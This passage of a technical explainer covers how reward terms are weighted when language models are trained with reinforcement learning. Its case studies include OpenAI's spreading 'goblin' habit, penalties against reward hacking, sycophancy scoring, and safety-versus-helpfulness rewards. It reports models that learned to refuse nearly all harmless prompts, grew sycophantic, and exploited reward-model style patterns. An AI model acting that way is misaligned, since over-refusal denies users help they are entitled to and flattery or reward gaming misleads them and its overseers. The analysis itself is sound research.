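Written grading instructions can have a similar effect. In a GRPO experiment with a 3B model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy with instructions that downplayed them. After 1,000 steps, the emphasis had raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values as likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. This suggests that the choice of values matters but the effect is modest.

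### The goblin habit

A reward for accuracy tends to discourage flattery, because flattery often conflicts with accuracy, but there may be nothing in the reward to discourage a harmless verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and it rose even more with GPT-5.4.

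The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting whose system prompt called for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other settings combined.

The prompt could explain some of this, so OpenAI checked whether training had amplified it. Its researchers took responses the model had generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Among the reward signals, the one for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

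This comparison measures the Δ for one reward term within each task, but the 76.2% gives only the direction of the gap. OpenAI did not publish the size of the gap or the weight of the reward. The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves, since responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways. OpenAI later found that its models also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, which suggests that the reward favoured a broader style.

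### How the habit spread to other settings

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses under the Nerdy prompt. Yet when OpenAI tracked the words during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Shared parameters could produce this pattern. If an update raises the log-odds of a rare word equally under two prompts, the word's frequency grows by the same factor under both. For example, it might rise from 1% to 4% of responses under one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% under the other.

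Training on the model's own output probably spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which responses from reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy them. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting.

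The spread was less even in released models. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the "Nerdy" personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under "Quirky", 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default, and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". These figures compare different models in everyday use, so they may not match what happened within one training run. System prompts that ask for plain, businesslike answers may also have reduced goblin mentions.

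A controlled experiment supports the idea that the training prompt affects how far a habit spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models to show one of four habits, including goblin mentions, under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity from its default state. The greater the change, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt it was learned under, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Earlier fine-tuning under the default prompt also made habits learned later under other prompts spread more widely. Because they taught the goblin habit through supervised fine-tuning, the experiment is better evidence about OpenAI's feedback loop than about the initial spread during reinforcement learning.

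### Whether anything opposed the goblins

OpenAI does not say whether any other reward term penalised creature words. If the Nerdy reward caused the increase in these words under the Nerdy prompt, they must have gained more reward from it than they lost on the other terms, but that loss could have been anything from zero to almost as much as the gain.

The increase without the Nerdy prompt is more informative, because the Nerdy reward did not apply there and a penalty from any other term should have made the words rarer. Perhaps no term penalised them much, or a penalty existed but rarely applied because the words were so uncommon. If one response in 10,000 mentions a goblin, only 0.16% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a mention. Transfer from the Nerdy prompt, where the words were common, could easily outweigh such an infrequent penalty.

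OpenAI's researchers could distinguish these explanations by publishing the same comparison for every reward term. They said that one signal "stood out", which implies that they looked at others, but neither a term that was neutral towards goblins nor one that mildly penalised them would have stood out.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid the words. The instruction limits how often users see the habit but doesn't remove the trained tendency.

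### Adding penalties during training

Designers can also add a counterweight on purpose, but they first need to know which habits the reward model favours. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model look for them while training runs. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

R = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

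Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their preference scores. It looks for flaws in the rollouts with positive advantages, because training already discourages the others. If it finds the same flaw in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description that a judge can apply to a single response. A second check rejects any description that overlaps with an existing penalty, and each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the current list. A penalty is removed when no sampled rollout triggers it.

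In this type of reward model, a score difference of d predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 62% for d = 0.5. A habit that incurs the 0.5 penalty therefore still raises the reward if it makes a response win more than 62% of comparisons against an otherwise similar one. Baldo and colleagues use mean-only advantages, so the penalty keeps this value on every prompt.

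They trained a 35B Qwen model for 200 steps to write either counselling replies or short stories. Separate benchmarks, marked from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories, served as the measure of real quality:

| Task and reward | Preference score near the end | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
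| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, preference only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Training on the preference score alone kept raising that score, but quality improved at first and then declined. Dynalize gave a lower preference score and better quality. Its benchmark scores also fell slightly from their peak, so it may have only slowed the decline.

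Without penalties, the habits spread widely. By the end of training, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns that Dynalize had found, such as asking several questions at once. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. They increased in the same way under Dynalize until the penalties included one that explicitly covered them. Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

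Some habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. In the story task, the share of reasoning passages naming the online forum that supplied the prompts grew from 1% to 59%. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a habit in the reasoning can become more common if it occurs alongside stories that score well.

The pattern counts are somewhat biased towards Dynalize because they come from the same judge and descriptions it trained against. The benchmark results are stronger evidence. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, but two other models graded the same conversations and found gaps at least as large. Most of the improvement was in style. Dynalize led by 1.14 points on whether replies sounded natural and unformulaic, but by only 0.19 on clinical accuracy and competence.

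Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons to its original 30,000, with the new ones favouring responses without the known patterns, and trained a new policy with the updated reward model. Quality again rose and then fell, and this time the policy exploited mostly different patterns. A fixed list of penalties might go out of date in the same way, which is a reason to keep updating it during the run.

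But Dynalize cannot penalise a habit before it shows up in the sample. If 1% of responses have the habit, a round has about a 4% chance of finding it in responses to at least two of the 16 prompts. At 10%, the chance is about 84%. These figures assume that the language model recognises every example as a flaw, and it might well overlook an occasional mention of a goblin.

### Comparing the counterweights

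The cases differ in how much a habit had to gain on the preference terms before it could spread. In GPT-4o, flattery had to gain more than it lost on the primary reward, and the update seems to have both increased the gain and reduced the loss. For the goblins, the required gain may have been close to zero, so a slight preference for playful metaphors was enough. Dynalize required a gain of more than 0.5, but only after it had found the habit.

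A habit that nothing opposes is also harder to notice. OpenAI had to reverse the GPT-4o update within days because flattery interfered with things that users and the company cared about. Mentions of goblins increased over several releases without sharply lowering any evaluation score.

The Nerdy reward was easy to remove because it served an optional setting. User ratings contain information that a developer may want to keep, so offsetting their side effects makes more sense than removing them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common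 among paying ones.

These reductions are large, but other differences between the two models may have contributed to them, and OpenAI again did not publish the weight. Baldo and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a counterweight works, because they compared training with and without one.

A penalty for sycophancy also has to exclude cases where the model agrees with a user who is right, or it will lower the reward for accurate answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader excludes them by checking whether the user's claim is valid before grading the response. It matched human labels on about 92% of the examples they checked, so a penalty based on it would still sometimes apply to the wrong responses.

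## Safety against helpfulness

A penalty for harmful answers must not also penalise similar but harmless ones, or the model learns to refuse harmless requests too. A refusal rarely contains anything harmful, so it scores well on safety, but it gives the user little, so it scores badly on helpfulness. Training makes refusals common on harmful requests and rare on harmless ones only if refusing earns a higher total weighted reward than answering on harmful requests and a lower one on harmless requests.

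### Refusal under a fixed weight

Suppose the composite reward is

R = helpfulness − ν × harm

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and ν is the weight on safety. If a refusal scores 0 on both, the net payoff of refusing is ν times the harm score of the answer the policy would otherwise give, minus that answer's helpfulness. In this invented example, every answer has a helpfulness of 0.8, and an imperfect classifier supplies the harm scores:

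| Request | Harm score of an answer | Refusing at ν = 2 | Refusing at ν = 3 | Refusing at ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.02 | −0.76 | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.70 |
| Harmful request in innocent wording | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Openly harmful request | 0.90 | +1.00 | +1.90 | +3.70 |

At a weight of 2, training favours answering the harmful request that is worded innocently. At 5, it favours refusing the harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). At 3, it favours both mistakes. No weight gets all four requests right without a better classifier, because the current one gives the harmless answer a higher harm score than the harmful answer to the disguised request.

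The mix of training prompts also affects whether the policy learns to refuse. Suppose ν is 2 and the policy can't tell openly harmful requests from harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusing both kinds then raises the average reward whenever more than one in six of these prompts is harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, varied the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer while training OpenAI models, and found a clear trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals.

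Mu and colleagues also describe a model that refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Its reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers on such prompts, so the model gained a lot of reward by refusing harmful prompts and lost almost none by refusing harmless ones. They traced the problem to the human comparisons. Only a third of the examples for harmless prompts included a refusal ranked as a bad response, so the data contained three times as many refusals ranked as good as refusals ranked as bad. These safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. Adding low-ranked refusals to the examples for harmless prompts produced a model that no longer refused everything.

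### Seven fixed weights

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested how well a fixed weight can balance safety against helpfulness. They asked people to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They also trained the cost model on labels of safe and unsafe responses, so that harmful responses get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

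They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on reward − ν × cost with seven values of ν, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model:

| Weight ν | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | Too much emphasis on helpfulness, at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | Better balance, but smaller improvements than with an adjustable weight |
| 5, 10, 100 | Too much emphasis on harmlessness, at the expense of helpfulness |

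One unit of cost offsets ν units of reward, so these exchange rates differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The useful range was narrow by comparison, and nobody could have predicted it from the two scores, because their scales are arbitrary.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The adjustable weight in Safe RLHF is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The designer chooses a limit on the average cost, and the training program searches for the weight that enforces it:

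1. Set the limit. Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two.
2. Choose a starting weight. Theirs was 1 or 0.5, depending on the round.
3. Update the policy using reward − λ × cost, divided by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't make the update larger.
4. Compare a moving average of the cost with the limit.
5. Raise λ if the average is above the limit and lower it if the average is below. Then return to step 3.

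Step 5 updates λ by adding α × λ × (average cost − limit) to its logarithm, where α sets the speed. In the later rounds, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3, so an average cost of −1 raises λ from 1 to about 1.08. If the average cost then drops to −4, λ falls to about 1.04.

The weight λ sets how many units of reward offset one unit of cost. It changes during training, but at any moment it is the same for every prompt. Adjusting it therefore can't correct a classifier that confuses harmless questions with harmful requests.

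It also controls only the average. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, which meets the limit even though one response in ten is clearly harmful. Adding easy, harmless prompts could have a similar effect by lowering the average cost and therefore λ. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

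Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful than the original. However, each round brought new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier explains only part of the improvement.

In theory, a fixed weight could do as well as the multiplier. If training solved the problem exactly, the best policy under a limit on average cost would also be best for one fixed weight, the value at which λ settles. With the multiplier, the designer doesn't need to find that value. The multiplier may also help because real training stops short of the exact solution, and a model that starts out giving many harmful answers needs a larger weight early in training than later. Dai and colleagues tested no fixed weights between 1 and 2 or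 between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

### Later versions of the cost limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the multiplier's theoretical guarantee covers only an average over the policies produced during training, while developers release a single model. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. The exchange rate is therefore zero below the limit and constant above it. This still allows an occasional harmful response, because the limit applies to the average cost.

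*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors that address that weakness more directly. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can prevent nine very safe responses from making up for a harmful one.

A designer can also combine fixed and adjustable weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps fixed weights on goals that may be traded off against one another and gives each hard limit its own multiplier. Girgis and colleagues found that, with GRPO, the order of adding and normalising affects how these multipliers work. Another drawback, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, is that Safe RLHF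 requires training a reward model and a cost model as well as the policy.

### Llama 2's switching rule

*Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of open models from Meta, avoids adding the two scores. Its developers tagged prompts that might draw unsafe responses. The reward is the safety score if the prompt has a tag or if the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Some invented scores show what this does:

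| Prompt | Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | Full answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Tagged | Refusal | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Untagged | Full answer | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | Full answer | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Untagged | Poor answer | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On tagged prompts, only the safety score counts, so no gain in helpfulness makes up for any loss of safety. On untagged prompts, only helpfulness counts unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case the reward depends only on safety. The reward never uses a weighted mix of the two scores.

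Because the score jumps at the threshold, the poor answer in the last row would score higher if it were slightly less safe. A safety score of 0.14 would then replace its helpfulness score of 0.05. The developers transformed and standardised the scores before training, but this does not change their order.

Needless refusals are most likely on harmless prompts that have a tag. The safety model offers some protection, because a tenth of its training data was helpfulness comparisons, which the developers found especially useful when both responses were safe. On untagged prompts, unsafe answers are the bigger risk. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If it caught the same share on untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers there would receive their full helpfulness score.

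### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Mu and colleagues' method, Rule-Based Rewards, starts from the order in which the responses should rank and works back to the weights. The total reward is

R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number that describes the response, usually a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement, such as "refuses" or "uses judgmental language", is true of it. Written rules rank combinations of these statements for each type of prompt. When the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with disallowed content.

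For each pair of responses, the fitting program calculates

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

and chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. The result is zero when the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a disallowed answer 3 and a polite refusal 1. The rule-based terms must then score the refusal at least 3 higher. If the helpfulness model gave the answer 6, they would have to score the refusal 6 higher.

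The exchange rate between safety and helpfulness depends on how strongly the helpfulness model prefers the wrong response. It is the same for all prompts of one type, so the fitted weights may be too small for prompts where that preference is unusually strong. It differs between types because refusing should raise the reward on one type and lower it on another. An automatic labeller assigns the type. Human labellers disagreed with it on about 15% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer and 10% of those it marked for refusal, and the reward may favour the wrong behaviour on such prompts.

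Members of the research team compared three large models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the needless refusals that came with training on human comparisons, but allowed a little more unsafe content. The human-comparison model in the table was trained after Mu and colleagues fixed the data that had made the previous version refuse everything.

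The fitting itself seems to matter less than the rules. Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand, at equal intervals from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, and tried the same weights multiplied by ten. These are the results for medium-sized models:

| Weights | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
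| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The larger hand-set weights made the model safer but also made it refuse needlessly, much as a single safety weight would. Fitting the weights gave the most even balance between safety and helpfulness, but it improved on the smaller hand-set weights mainly in how the model refused. Those smaller weights were probably too small to outweigh the effect of style on the helpfulness model's score.

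### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what it wanted the model to do with risky requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that scores the safety of the answer instead of asking whether the model should have refused. The reward is

R = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response can also earn helpfulness indirectly, by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Take a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses, with invented scores:

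| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A small increase in safety raises the reward helpfulness/safety times as much as an equal increase in helpfulness. This ratio is 3 for the detailed answer and 0.1 for the bare refusal, so training mainly pushes the detailed answer to be safer and the refusal to be more helpful. As with gating, a response that completely fails on one score gets no reward from the other.

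However, the product does not make safety absolute. The detailed answer still scores higher than the bare refusal, and would until its safety fell below about 0.11. The reward works best if the policy sometimes produces the third kind of response, which OpenAI made more likely by first fine-tuning the model on examples.

In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They rated the new model's response as more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Results were similar for GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses as safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate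 or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled comparison is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. But the controlled comparison changed the fine-tuning examples along with the reward, and Yuan and colleagues did not test a weighted sum of the same two scores. Their results therefore support training for safe, partial answers more than they support multiplying the scores.

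### Charging for refusals

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a clearer test of what happens when refusing is free. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B only on harmful prompts, using a safety classifier as the source of the reward. The safety-only version gave 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid version gave at most −10 for an unsafe response and at most −5 for a refusal. Any other response received its score from a helpfulness model. Two other models then judged the results (these figures are for the mode without reasoning):

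| Training | Refusals | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by a larger Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

Under the safety-only reward, refusing was the surest way to score 1, so the policy learned to refuse almost everything. The hybrid reward cut the refusal rate to 5.3%, while safety fell by 1.9 points as measured by WildGuard and 13.2 points as measured by the other judge. Since about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, the low refusal rate means that the model usually responded to harmful requests without refusing outright.

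A break-even calculation shows how much risk the hybrid reward allows. Suppose a safe answer that isn't a refusal would score h, and an attempt at one turns out unsafe with probability p. If an unsafe response scores −10 and a refusal −5, attempting an answer pays when

p < (h + 5) / (h + 10)

With h = 0, the policy scores higher on average by attempting an answer whenever the risk is below 50%. If that limit is too high, a designer could lower the score for unsafe responses. A score of −100, for example, would reduce the limit to 5% for h = 0. The penalty for refusing could also depend on the prompt, as it does in Rule-Based Rewards, so that refusing an openly harmful request carries no penalty.

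### Rewarding reasoning and answers separately

All of these designs give the whole response a single reward. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, instead used two conflicting terms, one to score the reasoning and the other to score the answer. They trained a 1.5B model to consider risky readings of a request while reasoning but finish with a safe answer, so that it would not refuse a harmless request merely because one reading was dangerous.

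When Kim and Kumar added the terms and applied the total to every token, the answer term reached its maximum early. It was the easier term and rose first, as length did in the mathematics experiments. The reasoning term then dominated training and pushed the model further than intended, which also made answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Kim and Kumar then calculated a separate advantage for each part of the response, so that a better reasoning score could not make up for a worse answer.

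The models received a score from 0 to 1 that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. Training with separate advantages for the terms scored 0.930, training with their sum scored 0.910, and rewarding only the final answer, as in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), scored 0.892. Each figure comes from one model made by averaging the parameters of four training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a 0.02 difference is chance. The instability of training with the summed reward is stronger evidence for separating the terms.

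## Choosing weights for an intended trade and checking the result

The calculations so far use a given set of weights to predict which features training will favour. A designer can also start from the trade they want and calculate the weights that produce it.

### Stating the trade and solving for the weights

The designer first states the trade, for example that one percentage point of accuracy is worth 250 tokens. If a correct answer scores 1, a point of accuracy adds 0.01 to the average reward, so the matching penalty is 0.01/250 = 0.00004 per token.

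*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues that summing objectives forces the developer to choose the trade before anyone has seen the results, and takes that choice away from the people it affects. Writing the trade in words helps a little with the second problem, because a product manager can disagree with a rate of 250 tokens per point but probably not with a weight of 0.00004.

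Next, the designer lists features that training should strengthen or suppress, and estimates what each one does to every reward term. A wanted feature needs a positive net payoff and an unwanted one needs a negative net payoff. In this invented example, c is the penalty per token:

| Feature | Gain in accuracy | Extra tokens | Wanted? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | 4 points | 600 | Yes | 0.04 − 600c > 0, so c < 0.000067 |
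| Restating the problem | 0.5 points | 300 | No | 0.005 − 300c < 0, so c > 0.000017 |

Any penalty between 0.000017 and 0.000067 makes the net payoff positive for the check and negative for restating the problem. The stated trade of 0.00004 is inside this range and gives net payoffs of +0.016 and −0.007, respectively.

Sometimes no length penalty produces the intended trade. If the check added only 1.5 points of accuracy and took 1,200 tokens, the penalty per token would have to be below 0.0000125 to keep the check but above 0.000017 to stop the model restating the problem. Any penalty large enough to stop the restating would also remove the check, because restating would take fewer tokens per point of accuracy (600 against 800). The designer would need another term, such as a small penalty for copying the prompt.

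When the reward has more terms, the designer can fix one weight at 1 and write one inequality per feature. Each inequality is linear in the weights, so a standard linear-programming routine will either find weights that satisfy them all or show that none exist.

The estimates need many rollouts. At around 50% accuracy, comparing 5,000 responses with a feature to 5,000 without it gives a standard error of about one percentage point. If the standard error were two points, a check with an estimated gain of 4 points could easily have a true gain of 2. The check's limit would then be 0.000033, and the chosen penalty would suppress the check. The limits also assume that the training code preserves the stated exchange rates between reward terms, which GDPO does not.

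### Running a short sweep

The range is a forecast based on the starting policy, and short training runs can test it. In this example, the runs could use penalties of 0.00002, 0.00004 and 0.00008. The check should become more common in the first two runs and less common in the third, where its net payoff is −0.008.

The designer can't rank these runs by total reward, because the total includes the penalty, which differs between runs. A policy with 60% accuracy and 1,000-token answers scores 0.58 at the lowest penalty and 0.52 at the highest, even though its behaviour is the same. The designer should record accuracy, length and the frequency of each feature separately, then work out how many tokens each run saved per point of accuracy lost.

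Evenly spaced weights can give uneven results. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) trained a 0.5B model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward model for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap in average scores between policies trained at neighbouring weights was about 5.9 times the smallest. Their method measures these gaps and moves the weights to even them out, which reduced the ratio to 2.9, although this figure varied widely between test batches. A designer can do something similar by hand by training the next policy at a weight between the two neighbours whose scores differ most.

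Jiang and colleagues also derive how fast the results move in a simple case, where the policy makes one choice under a KL penalty and the two weights are w and 1 − w. Apart from a factor between 0.7 and 1, the speed is

β × Var(r₁ − r₂)

with the variance taken over the responses of the policy trained at that weight. A change in weight has most effect while the policy still produces both responses that favour one term and responses that favour the other. Once nearly all its responses make the same trade, the same change does very little.

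### Predicting the sweep from existing policies

Each run in a sweep costs time and computing power. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the result of training on a weighted reward from policies that were each trained on a single term. Under the exact formula for the best policy, adding rewards means multiplying probabilities. If πₖ is the policy trained on term k alone, the policy for weights w₁ to wₙ is proportional to

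π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^w₁ × … × (πₙ/π₀)^wₙ

PoEM applies this to one token at a time, which is an approximation. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 under the starting policy, 0.20 under the correctness policy and 0.05 under the brevity policy. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, the token gets 0.10 × 2 × 0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.14, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. After one training run per term, the designer can preview any set of weights without further training.

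On mathematics problems, Hamidieh and colleagues trained one policy for correctness and one for length, then predicted the results for three mixtures of the two reward terms. To check the predictions, they trained a policy on each mixture with reinforcement learning. The predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and the predicted length was within 15 tokens. The better of the two single-term policies was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

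They also varied the weight on short reasoning from 0.25 to 4 in a tool-calling task. In both the predictions and the training results, reasoning was much shorter at weights of 1 or more than at 0.25, with similar correctness. At the two largest weights, the predicted reasoning was somewhat shorter than the reasoning after training. A designer who checked such predictions first could avoid running three expensive experiments that all produce short reasoning.

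Some of the remaining error is ordinary variation between training runs. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed for nine mixtures of programmatic rewards. PoEM and the repeated run had the same median error in reward, though the repeated run had a smaller error on six of the nine mixtures. In these tests they had to strengthen the combined policy by a calculated factor because it would otherwise have stayed too close to the starting policy.

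PoEM can also estimate the effect of a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the existing terms. It first calculates a coverage score, which measures how well the existing policies account for the new reward on sample responses. Of 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed badly, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage.

The method assumes that all the policies started from the same model and were trained with a KL penalty, which some large training runs omit. The language models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that the sample responses may not include a rare exploit, in which case the prediction would be wrong even though coverage looked good. PoEM therefore seems useful for narrowing down the weights, but checking for reward hacking still requires a real training run.

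### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Some trades cannot be achieved with any set of weights. Plotting the best achievable score on one term against the score on another gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, of policies that cannot improve one score without lowering the other. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a weighted sum as a straight line moved across this plot until it just touches the curve, with the weights setting the line's slope. If the curve is concave, meaning it bulges outwards, a small change in slope moves the point of contact a short way. If part of the curve bends inwards, the line never touches that part.

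For example, suppose short answers have a brevity score of 1 and a quality score of 0.60, long answers have 0 and 0.90, and medium answers have a brevity score of 0.5. With a weight of 1 on quality, the kind of answer with the highest total depends on how good the medium answers are:

| Weight on brevity | Medium answers have quality 0.80 | Medium answers have quality 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Long | Long |
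| 0.25 | Medium | Long |
| 0.35 | Medium | Short |
| 0.50 | Short | Short |

A straight line between the short and long answers passes through a quality of 0.75 at medium length. Medium answers with a quality of 0.80 are above this line and earn the highest reward at any weight between 0.2 and 0.4. If their quality is 0.70, they are below the line and never earn the highest reward, so the policy switches directly from long answers to short ones at a weight of 0.3.

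The literature seems divided on whether this matters for language models. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that it does, because the scores depend on the model's parameters in a highly non-linear way. But *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose at random. Random choice fills in the dent in the trade-off curve. For example, a policy that gives long answers half the time and short ones the other half averages 0.75 on quality and 0.5 on brevity, which beats medium answers with a quality of 0.70.

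The theorem doesn't help much if a designer wants medium-length answers, because a random mixture of very long and very short answers can have the right average length but may satisfy nobody. At a weight of 0.3, every mixture of the two also has the same total reward, so the weight doesn't determine which one training produces.

A KL penalty breaks the tie and smooths the jump, but the change can still be steep. Suppose the three kinds of answer start out equally common and medium answers have a quality of 0.70. With β = 25, long answers fall from 86% of responses at a brevity weight of 0.2 to 7% at 0.4. With β = 1,000, corresponding to DeepSeek-R1's KL coefficient, almost the whole change happens between 0.295 and 0.305 (ignoring GRPO's rescaling), so a sweep in steps of 0.1 would show only the two extremes.

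*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for a standard setting without a KL penalty: the best achievable total is a piecewise-linear function of the weights. Its slope with respect to each weight is the average score on that term. Scores therefore stay constant over a range of weights and change abruptly at the edge of that range.

Adjusting the weight during training, as Safe RLHF does, doesn't remove this limit. Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, argues that weighted sums of losses cause many tuning problems that are almost impossible to detect. A later post by Korshunova let a program search for the weight that would meet a set limit on one loss. On a curve that bent the wrong way, some runs missed the curve and some ignored the limit, because the program was still optimising a weighted sum at every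 step. (Losses are minimised, so there the troublesome curve is the concave one.)

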